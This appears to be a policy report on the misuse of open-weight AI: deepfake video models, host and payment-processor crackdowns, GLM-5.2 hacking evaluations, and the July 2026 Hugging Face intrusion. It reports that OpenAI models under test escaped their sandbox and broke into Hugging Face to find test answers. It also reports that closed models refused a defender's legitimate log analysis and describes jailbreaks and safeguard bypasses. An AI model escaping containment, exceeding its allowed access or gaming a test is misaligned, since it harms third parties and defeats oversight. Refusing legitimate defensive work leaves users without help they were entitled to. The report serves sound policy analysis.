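Video generators improved quickly in 2025, and people adapted the open ones for pornography as they had adapted Stable Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues tried to find out which models people used to make non-consensual sexual videos. Searching for those videos would have been unethical and often illegal, so the researchers measured sexual content in general and assumed that the models popular for it were also popular for non-consensual videos.

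They first listed every general-purpose open video generator on Hugging Face from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month, which gave ten model families. They then searched for each name on three ordinary and three sexual Reddit forums and recorded the number of results. On Civitai and a site that archives its models, they counted results with the filter against sexual content switched off and on, and took the difference as the number of sexual variants. Each figure below is a model family's share of all results for the ten:

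| Model family | Ordinary Reddit forums | Sexual Reddit forums | Ordinary variants, Civitai and archive | Sexual variants, Civitai and archive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 16% | 40% | 41% | 62% |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 24% | 46% | 9% | 8% |
| HunyuanVideo | 9% | 6% | 24% | 16% |
| LTX-Video | 11% | Under 1% | 3% | 6% |
| The other six | 41% | 8% | 24% | 9% |

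Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together accounted for 86% of the results on the sexual forums, compared with 40% on the ordinary ones. On Civitai, Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos but also 91% of the ordinary ones, so much of its dominance in pornography may reflect its popularity.

The method has other weaknesses. A Reddit search result can be a complaint that a model is bad at nudity, and "Wan" and "Cosmos" are also ordinary words. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that some sexual videos are cartoons, although they saw no sign that this was especially common with the models they studied. They also left out videos made by animating a picture from an image generator. Their comparison with Grok puts Wan's share of sexual results at 1.39 times its share of ordinary ones, but their main Reddit figures imply 2.54 times, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The broader finding,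 that a few models supply most of this activity, holds on both Reddit and Civitai.

This concentration means one developer's decisions can matter a great deal. In its technical report on Wan, Alibaba says in one sentence that it filtered sexual material from the training data. Either the filter missed a lot or users restored the model's ability to generate such material by fine-tuning it. Alibaba did not reply when the researchers asked for details.

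Licence terms appear to have mattered less. Five of the ten models had licences that prohibited NCII. One of these was Stable Video Diffusion, whose licence had two sections on the subject, yet it was the model mentioned most often on the sexual forums. Sexual content can be consensual, so this does not prove that users broke the licence, but it gives no sign that the terms discouraged them.

In January 2026 the IWF reported that it had found 26,362% more realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 than in 2024, or about 265 times as many. Many showed real, recognisable victims. A percentage this high implies that the IWF found very few in 2024, and it covers only the videos that analysts discovered. Even so, these videos had been rare and became common enough for analysts to find them regularly. The percentage does not show how many came from open models.

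### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai joined Thorn's voluntary commitments on child safety in 2024 but continued to host model variants for generating images of real adults. It began to change its policy when payment companies objected to the site's content. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site banned several kinds of pornography, made content depicting real people harder to find, and stopped creators from earning money from that content.

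This was not enough to keep the processor. Civitai announced that from 23 May 2025 it would pause card payments for memberships and for Buzz, the site's currency for generating pictures, as reported in 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person, including harmless fan art of film characters. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and says the company had to complete it that week. It also mentions the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a newly signed American law against publishing intimate images without consent.

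Financial pressure seems to have determined when Civitai acted and how far it went. Its payment partners set the deadline, and the American law did not require anyone to delete fan art. But the law may have made payment companies more nervous, as may 404 Media's repeated reporting that people used the site to make non-consensual pornography. Disapproval alone had not made Civitai ban these variants, though it may have helped once it reached companies that Civitai depended on.

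The ban did not restore card payments on the main site. Civitai later reported that the number of people buying Buzz had fallen from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in the month before the report. It still refused to give up pornography. It kept its main site and expanded a more restricted one, Civitai Green, where customers could pay by card. The law also affected Civitai directly when it blocked users in the UK, citing the country's Online Safety Act.

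A competitor, Tensor.Art, soon "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, also because of payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes payment processors as the final judges of what is easy to find online. This is concerning because they answer to neither the victims nor the public, and their rules can remove lawful material along with the abuse.

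### Where the banned models went

Civitai's users had begun organising on Discord to save the models before the ban. The company gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their work, and volunteers used the time to copy other people's models too. They put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Other models went to the archive site that Kamachee and colleagues searched.

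Five thousand is about a seventh of the 34,439 variants that Hawkins and colleagues had counted five months earlier. The two counts probably cover somewhat different models, and many more copies may be on private computers. Still, someone looking for a variant that depicts a particular person could no longer rely on one well-organised catalogue.

The new copies broke Hugging Face's rule on consent, but the company was slow to enforce it. Kamachee and colleagues report that some stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. In July 2025 a journalist sent the company links to models for making sexual images of actresses and other celebrities. Hugging Face removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Most of the uploaders still appeared to have accounts when the outlet published a follow-up,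 *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*.

Hugging Face presents itself as an ethical company, so journalists could embarrass it by showing that it broke its own rules. This got individual files removed but did not make the company look for the rest. The criticism of GPT-4chan three years earlier had concerned a single model by a well-known researcher, a much easier case than thousands of uploads by strangers.

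Microsoft's withdrawal of its VibeVoice speech code in September 2025 is a better example of a developer acting on its own norm, because there is no sign that a court or payment company told it to. But Microsoft could stop only its own distribution of the model. Others could choose whether to follow, and a copy stayed on Hugging Face.

In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven words that often appear in the names of models for making NCII or CSAM, and found more than 29,000 models. Some of the words, such as "realistic" and "girl", are also common in the names of lawful models, so the number is only a rough sign of how much searching a host would have to do.

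### What people asked Hugging Face's tools to do

Hugging Face also offers Spaces, web pages where visitors can try a model without downloading it. The model usually runs on Hugging Face's computers, so the company could screen requests and pictures as a closed service does.

For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) of the European non-profit AI Forensics collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks in June 2026. They had a language model read the code of those that produced pictures or video to look for moderation. Only 3% showed signs of checking the output, and none checked the prompts or uploaded pictures. The researchers also tested nine leading image-editing models, and seven complied with a simple request to undress a woman in a picture, who does not exist.

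The team published its own image-editing Spaces to find out what visitors wanted. These Spaces recorded requests but always returned an error. In a week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A language model classified 73% of these as sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests, or about three fifths of all submissions, were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in an uploaded picture. Women made up 95% of the people in those pictures. The model also classified 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, as targeting a child.

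It is doubtful that the 73% is a lower bound, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they had not advertised their tools as sexual. They recorded no accounts, so a few persistent people could have sent many of the requests, particularly since everyone received an error and could try again with different words. They also could not tell how many of the people in the pictures were real. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary-looking tools attract this use, but not that three quarters of their users want it.

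Only 3.6% of the requests involved someone recognisable. This suggests a limit to Civitai's ban, which removed variants trained on particular people. An editing model can work from a single photograph, so a person who wants a fake nude of a classmate no longer needs anyone to train a variant on her.

WIRED reported the findings on 28 July 2026. Two days later Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), wrote to Hugging Face to ask what, if anything, it was doing to protect women and children from exploitation. In August the researchers built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce NCII. An update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) says the prototype worked on Hugging Face's Spaces, so the company could not easily argue that screening them was technically impossible.

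### What r/LocalLLaMA members want from openness

The Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA is one of the largest communities of people who run text models at home. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) gathered 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used a program to sort the posts by topic, then closely analysed 134 of the most discussed ones. One researcher did all the coding, though the team discussed it regularly. The study therefore shows which views members expressed and how they argued for them, but not what share of members held each view.

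Some members insisted that a model was open only if its developer published the data and code. Others cared mainly about what they could do with the weights. They wanted to keep private information on their own computers, and one used a model in therapy, where patients' words had to stay confidential. Some had seen a company's unannounced update break their work, which cannot happen with a file they control. Another calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest online service.

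Members saw little danger in letting people fine-tune models freely. They argued that bad actors would exist whatever anyone published, and that restricting trusted hosts would send people to riskier sources. Some even welcomed releases for making laws against AI harder to enforce. The argument about hosts has some merit, because a file from an unknown source may contain malicious code. But it holds only if people who lose a convenient source keep looking.

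Many members also disliked refusals, and one compared a limited model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used variants with the refusals removed for writing horror stories and for erotic role-play. Lee and colleagues describe these variants as popular but do not count them, and a count would not measure misuse because a novelist and a fraudster may download the same file.

The forum did have norms, and they changed what people did. Commenters challenged exaggerated test results, and the makers often ran new tests or released better versions. Two developers published the code of their apps after other members encouraged them. When one member could not afford to train larger versions of a model, others donated the computing power. But these norms rewarded useful, shareable work. Members had little reason to enforce a norm against misuse, because most of them thought misuse was unavoidable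 or somebody else's problem. In the face-swapping project that Widder and colleagues studied, by contrast, the leaders saw abusive requests and banned the people who made them.

### Whether imperfect barriers reduce misuse

The forum's view resembles what Kamachee and colleagues call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. If capable models are already available, a careful developer or host achieves nothing, because misusers will go elsewhere. The researchers reply that a barrier can reduce harm even if determined people get past it. Casual users may give up, and many people who make sexual fakes are teenagers with little technical skill.

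Their main evidence comes from online piracy. One review concluded that removing links to pirated films and music from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though people could still find the pirated copies. This supports the general point, but the comparison is imperfect. Someone who fails to find a pirated film can buy it, but someone who wants a sexual picture of a classmate has no lawful substitute and might either give up or search harder.

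A direct test would compare the number of victims before and after a host changed its rules. Nobody appears to have done this for Civitai's ban. The fall in Buzz purchases can't substitute for that comparison, because people who wanted to make lawful pictures also lost the ability to pay by card.

The requests to AI Forensics' Spaces indirectly support the friction argument. People sent them to a stranger's web page although they could have downloaded a model and run it in private. Presumably some did not know how, and others did not want to bother. If Hugging Face had blocked such tools, the first group would have needed another easy service, so a barrier at one host works best when other hosts adopt it too. Tensor.Art followed Civitai, but Hugging Face was open to the archivists.

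Barriers are also less likely to deter people who enjoy getting around them. The volunteers who moved 5,000 models were organised and skilled, and their work made the models available again to people who lacked that skill and organisation. A host that removed such uploads quickly would make the effort less worthwhile. Friction therefore seems to deter casual misuse, but how much harm it prevents depends on how long the easy alternatives stay online.

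### Grok and the limits of closed control

Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, showed how people can misuse a service that takes almost no effort to use. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. They did not need to download anything or find a picture elsewhere. A researcher counted 7,751 sexualised images in a single hour on 8 January 2026. This was the peak rather than the average rate, and "sexualised" covers more than nudity.

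Kamachee and colleagues had already found people using Grok for sexual video. Grok accounted for 12.7% of the sexual results in their Reddit sample in November 2025, and they note that xAI had deliberately allowed sexual video. However, Grok's results were much less skewed towards sexual content than Wan's.

The episode suggests that keeping weights private is not enough to prevent mass abuse. xAI could see requests, filter them and close accounts, but this did not protect anyone until the company did so. After a public backlash, X limited some of the images, but NBC News reported that Grok would still make them.

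The xAI case is weaker evidence that open models are no more dangerous than closed ones. xAI could still change its service for every user at once, and governments and journalists knew whom to pressure. Nobody could change all the copies of Wan on people's own computers. But a tool's ease of use may affect the volume of casual abuse more than whether its weights are public. A badly controlled closed service can produce more images in a day than a skilled hobbyist would make in a year.

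### New laws on images and tools

American federal law deals mainly with the images. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones (Dupree, Hanlon and Laub, 2026, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now in Full Effect*). Since 19 May 2026, many platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule the Federal Trade Commission enforces (Traverse Legal, *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained*). The law helps victims whose pictures are on a social network, but it does little about a model variant on Hugging Face that has not yet produced a picture, or about pictures that someone keeps private.

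Arkansas went further in April 2025 by allowing its attorney general to sue the developer or provider of a tool used to make a deepfake if the tool lacked "reasonable safeguards". For an open-weight model, the result might depend on whether a court accepts a filter that any user can switch off as a reasonable safeguard.

A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making and publicly sharing sexual fakes of people without their consent. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on the tools used to make them, starting on 2 December. The ban covers AI systems that are designed to create such images or lack reasonable safeguards against creating them, as well as people who use these systems to depict someone without consent. The UK government had said it would criminalise creating sexual deepfakes, after critics objected that the Online Safety Act covered only sharing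 them. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* says the UK has also taken steps to ban "nudify" apps.

A ban on tools should be easier to enforce against a company like xAI, or a Space hosted by Hugging Face, than against someone running a downloaded model. Punishing people who share images may also lead some to make them elsewhere. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes users who responded to the growing legal risk by learning to make the images in private. If those images stay private, victims may be spared some public humiliation, but police and hosts will have fewer chances to find the people making them.

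## An open model used in defence and the dispute over open weights, June to July 2026

On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, a large language model suited to programming and other long tasks. By mid-July two governments had tested how well it could break into computers, and the model host Hugging Face had used it to investigate a break-in on its own systems. Defenders had built detectors and classifiers from open models before, but in this case a defender relied on a near-frontier open model during an emergency. The US government was then considering restrictions on Chinese open models, so the case quickly became part of a political argument.

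### How close GLM-5.2 came to the best closed models

AISI gave GLM-5.2 and several other models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks needed some technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest would usually need ten or more years of experience in the field. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months before it.

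AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Nobody was defending the network, so a real company with alert staff would be a harder target.

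AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range depends on only two open models. The other, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old closed model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new.

The open models were much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

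| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One full-length run on the simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| A short task that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| A short task that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

Someone who runs the weights privately pays for chips and electricity instead, so these prices are only a rough guide to a misuser's costs.

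The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. It rates GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability and close to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In one test, CAISI gave models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and scored how far each model got towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 38% and GPT-5.5 41%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced two months before GLM-5.2, scored 57%.

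CAISI ran these tests on versions of the closed models with their external filters switched off. The public could use Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 only with the filters on, and Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. An attacker comparing the available tools would therefore have found GLM-5.2 more competitive than it was in the tests.

Defenders could use the same ability. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by Semgrep, which makes code-checking tools. The models had to find places where a program would let one user open another user's records. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that combines how many flaws a model finds with how many of its reports are correct. Two set-ups using Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, while Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%. A security team could evidently get good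 results from an open model, but the software around the model mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI sent 30 hacking requests with a stated malicious or unauthorised purpose to GLM-5.2. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. But it never refused on ten tasks from the Chrome test, where the prompts called for a working attack and gave no malicious purpose.

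SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found even fewer refusals. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The two sets of results are compatible if GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when a request states a bad purpose, which an attacker can leave out. Opus 4.7 would probably also have refused the same requests from a security team with a good reason to make them.

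CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

All these tests used the model as Z.ai supplied it, with its refusals intact, so CAISI treats its own results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse. Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model. The Next Web reports that another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request on two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

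About a week after the release, Saxe wrote in a post, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, that privacy mattered more to attackers than refusals did. An attacker who used a hosted model left a record of his methods and targets with the company running it, which investigators could examine later. GLM-5.2 could run on eight high-end chips "in a warehouse somewhere" and leave no such record. Saxe expected criminals to start selling access to unrestricted copies.

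His explanation is plausible, but he had no figures for how many attackers the records had deterred. Neither government's assessment documents a real attack carried out with GLM-5.2. Saxe wanted defenders to get the strongest closed models sooner and more widely, even if some attackers also got access. He did not conclude that governments should try to stop open releases.

### What the lag gives defenders

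AISI calls the lag preparation time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models continued to trail by four to seven months, one of similar ability would arrive between August and November. AISI warned that its measurements could not predict whether open developers would match those jumps. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's next model had strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview's.

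During the window, defenders have to find the flaws that a stronger model would expose, write fixes, and get everyone who runs the software to install them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Finding flaws is increasingly quick compared with the other steps. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) mentions that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, disclosed 442 flaws in three days that July. People had probably found them with AI, though nobody had confirmed this. Every organisation that runs Linux then had to decide which updates it needed and when it could safely restart its machines.

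A shorter lag hurts slow organisations most. If a hospital updates its equipment every six months, a lag of six to ten months always leaves time for at least one update, but a lag of four months may not.

The window is also most useful to defenders whom the AI companies have admitted to their restricted programmes. Others benefit when their suppliers fix the software they use, but they cannot use the strongest models to examine their own systems. An intruder broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, when the company was not in OpenAI's programme.

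### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, says the intruder got in through the systems that process uploaded datasets and accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models or datasets. An AI-assisted monitoring system first flagged the intrusion by connecting signals that staff might otherwise have missed among routine alerts.

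The intruder was an AI agent, a system in which a model plans and carries out a long task with software tools. It had worked over a weekend and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff needed to use this log to work out what had happened, which credentials the agent had touched, and which traces were decoys.

The team first tried leading closed models through commercial services. The analysis required submitting large amounts of malicious code and real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers and used it to analyse the full log. The company said this let it do in hours what would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left Hugging Face.

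Hugging Face did not yet know who had sent the agent. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, with their refusals reduced and the usual filters off. The models got out of the restricted test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

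Hugging Face published a longer report on 27 July and named the closed models it had tried as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July.

### Whether Hugging Face needed open weights

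In this incident, a defender found a capable open model useful when closed ones refused to help. It is unclear how much harm this prevented. The company estimated the saving of days itself and did not publish a timed comparison. Some accounts also overstate GLM-5.2's role. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, writes that Hugging Face used it to detect and respond to the breach. According to the disclosure, GLM-5.2 was used to analyse the log, but the model behind the alarm is not named.

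A closed model might have done the same work if Hugging Face had arranged access in advance. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets approved security teams use its models for defence, but OpenAI added Hugging Face only after the incident. The best closed models were considerably better at hacking than GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests, so they might also have been better at understanding an attack.

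Vetted access would have had drawbacks. Hugging Face would have had to send an outside company a log that mentioned its own credentials. If it had used OpenAI's programme, it would also have sent the evidence to the company whose models had broken in, before anyone at Hugging Face knew those models were responsible. Defenders also have to apply before an emergency, when they may not know they will need access. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, advised companies to test a capable open-weight model before they need one and not to count on an exception process as a fallback. Lee disclosed that he co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident.

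These are good reasons for some defenders to keep a capable model on their own computers, and they support the claim about access better than most of the detectors did. But they do not show that developers must publish each new model as soon as it is ready. GLM-5.2 was less than a month old when Hugging Face used it. If an open model from the previous winter could have sorted the same log, releasing GLM-5.2 several months later would have made little difference to Hugging Face. The company did not report trying an older or smaller model, so nobody can tell whether one would have worked.

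The case also gives almost no evidence of how much GLM-5.2 helps attackers, because closed models carried out the break-in. It does weaken the assumption that a model is safely contained as long as its developer keeps the weights. OpenAI did not prevent the break-in even though it still controlled these models' weights. It later deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model.

Hugging Face wrote that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and said it was passing its experience on to the providers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, who went further and saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". That doesn't follow from the incident, because a provider that knows who is asking can relax its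 filters for investigators and keep them for strangers. OpenAI's programme is meant to do roughly this.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". That helps in an emergency, but criminals have the same advantage. Delangue has also argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reported that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated. He thinks attackers move faster because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

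Papadatos's point fits the case of Hugging Face, which was unusual in having machine-learning engineers, suitable chips, and enough familiarity with open models to switch to one during an incident. Few hospitals could do this. A security company could run the model for them, but they would then depend on an outside supplier again, although they could choose among several if the weights were public. Papadatos concluded that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". His argument is strongest where most potential victims are slow to respond, and weaker for organisations like Hugging Face.

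### The open letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the open letter in support of open weights. Microsoft posted the same text with a longer list of signatories. Dario Amodei's reply, published by Anthropic on 27 July, agreed with much of it:

| Issue | The letter | Amodei |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A ban on open models | Opposes it | Opposes it |
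| Effect on defence | Defenders need models comparable to the attackers' | Wide access may well help attackers more |
| Effect on safeguards | Many outsiders can find flaws and build protections | Open weights do not necessarily make this easier |
| Testing | Wants thorough evaluation, with protections based on "real and demonstrated harms" | Wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed |
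| Distillation (training one model on another's output) | Usually legitimate; use targeted laws against unlawful copying | Stop it when companies do it on an industrial scale |

The disagreement about testing matters most for policy. Protections that wait for demonstrated harm come after someone has suffered it, when the developer can no longer recall the weights. But testing before release can delay a model over a danger that never appears. Amodei would limit such delays by exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Seger et al. and Kapoor et al. had a similar disagreement in 2023 and 2024 about who should bear the burden of proof.

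The letter's argument about safeguards relies on a comparison with open-source software, whose code many people can examine and repair. Researchers have used open weights to develop protections. For example, EleutherAI, which signed the letter, has experimented with filtered training data. But flaws in a model are harder to repair than flaws in ordinary code, as Seger and colleagues had argued, and the letter does not explain how a safeguard built by outsiders would reach the people running modified copies.

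It also argues that closed models create a few single points of failure, since people can breach or misuse them without outsiders seeing it. The Hugging Face incident gave this argument some support. Publishing more models would reduce dependence on any one company, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's test from escaping.

Amodei's main example of attackers gaining more than defenders was biology, where he thought defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. Hugging Face's success in analysing a log within hours is therefore little evidence about defence in biology.

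Amodei's argument is about how long defence takes, and he gave no estimate of how much an open model would help an attacker. Kapoor and colleagues had pointed out that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 readily answered sensitive biology questions, but this would be more worrying if CAISI had also shown that the answers were accurate and hard to find elsewhere. Amodei said that rigorous tests before release should settle such questions. He also allowed that new methods might make open weights safer, citing the modular training that Anthropic had developed with AE Studio.

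Neither document gives much support to the idea that responsible builders can curb misuse through norms. The letter asks policymakers for computing power, shared data and restraint, but its signatories promise nothing about how they will test or release their own models. Amodei favoured mandatory testing instead.

### Who stood to gain

In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) doubts that principle alone explains the letter. Nvidia sells the chips used to run open models, and as OpenAI and Anthropic design their own chips, it may rely more on customers who run those models. Replit, which sells a programming service built on other companies' models, benefits when those models get cheaper. Its president said Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". OpenAI sells access to closed models, but it may have feared that the government would decide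 which models companies can offer. Security companies including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also signed. Their view of what defenders need deserves some weight, though cheap models would also lower their costs.

Anthropic had a large financial interest on the other side. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, it was the only frontier AI company that declined to sign. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to go public. Cheap, capable open models threaten the prices it charges. Amodei denied wanting a ban to protect the business, and said that banning American companies from using Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping misuse. Mandatory testing could still hold back some of Anthropic's rivals, but it would also apply to Anthropic's own models.

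Leading laboratories and their allies were accused of lobbying privately against open models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months, but did not say which ones. Both camps' interests are a reason to check their factual claims, and the evaluations of GLM-5.2 and the record of the Hugging Face incident allow a partial check.

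### Restrictions that Washington considered

The letter responded to a real possibility that the US would restrict Chinese models. According to Axios, the US Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List in 2025, which would effectively have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. Officials also discussed a public warning about Chinese models, and an order allowing American companies to host them only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared the plans would stifle innovation stopped them. Interest revived in July 2026 after Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3, which was close to the best American models and whose weights Moonshot planned to publish on 27 July.

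That month officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration still supported open-weight models in general. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, says that officials had also discussed banning American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models, but backed off after Silicon Valley protested.

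A ban on use by American companies would have been a poor way to prevent attacks. As Amodei pointed out, the people likely to misuse a model are seldom legitimate American businesses, and those people could still download it. Sherman adds that such a ban would have kept Hugging Face from using the model it turned to when the American ones refused. He accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden flaws and wants officials to weigh particular uses and risks instead of sorting models by country. The risk of hidden flaws might still make it reasonable to restrict a model's use by companies that handle sensitive data, but this would guard against espionage or sabotage more than against criminal misuse.

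President Trump also signed an order in June creating a voluntary process for reviewing new models before release, which officials launched on 2 July, Semafor reported. Under the framework that followed, companies could submit closed models to the government for review on agreed security terms. The text said that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish the framework.

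Leaving open models out was odd from a safety standpoint. In June the administration had used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks, after reports that someone had got around Fable's hacking safeguards. This was possible because Anthropic ran the models. A check before release would have mattered more for GLM-5.2, because no order could recall its weights once they were published. A voluntary American process was unlikely to attract Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen models. But American companies also publish open weights, and the framework did not ask them to submit those models.

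Uren mentioned reports that the Chinese government was considering export controls on open-weight models, and he doubted that it would long tolerate the release of powerful models with easily removed safeguards. Chinese developers, however, had a commercial reason to keep releasing open weights. Z.ai's director of product, Zixuan Li, had said in November 2025 that openness was necessary "for people to use our models", particularly abroad, where the company still had to win acceptance.

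## GLM-5.3: a delayed release and what followed, August to December 2026

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face had used in July. The company said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it gave selected security partners access first. By early September anyone could download the weights. Z.ai had briefly accepted the kind of restraint that critics wanted from open developers, so the following months give some idea of what it can achieve.

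### A two-week hold

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards success. The company wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, but that its skill at building exploits (working attacks that use a flaw) grew more than the designers intended. If so, developers may be unable to train a model for defence without also making it better at attack.

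Z.ai reported these results:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw in a program | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Get as far as possible from a known flaw in Chrome to a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym | Complete attack-building tasks, out of 869, in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

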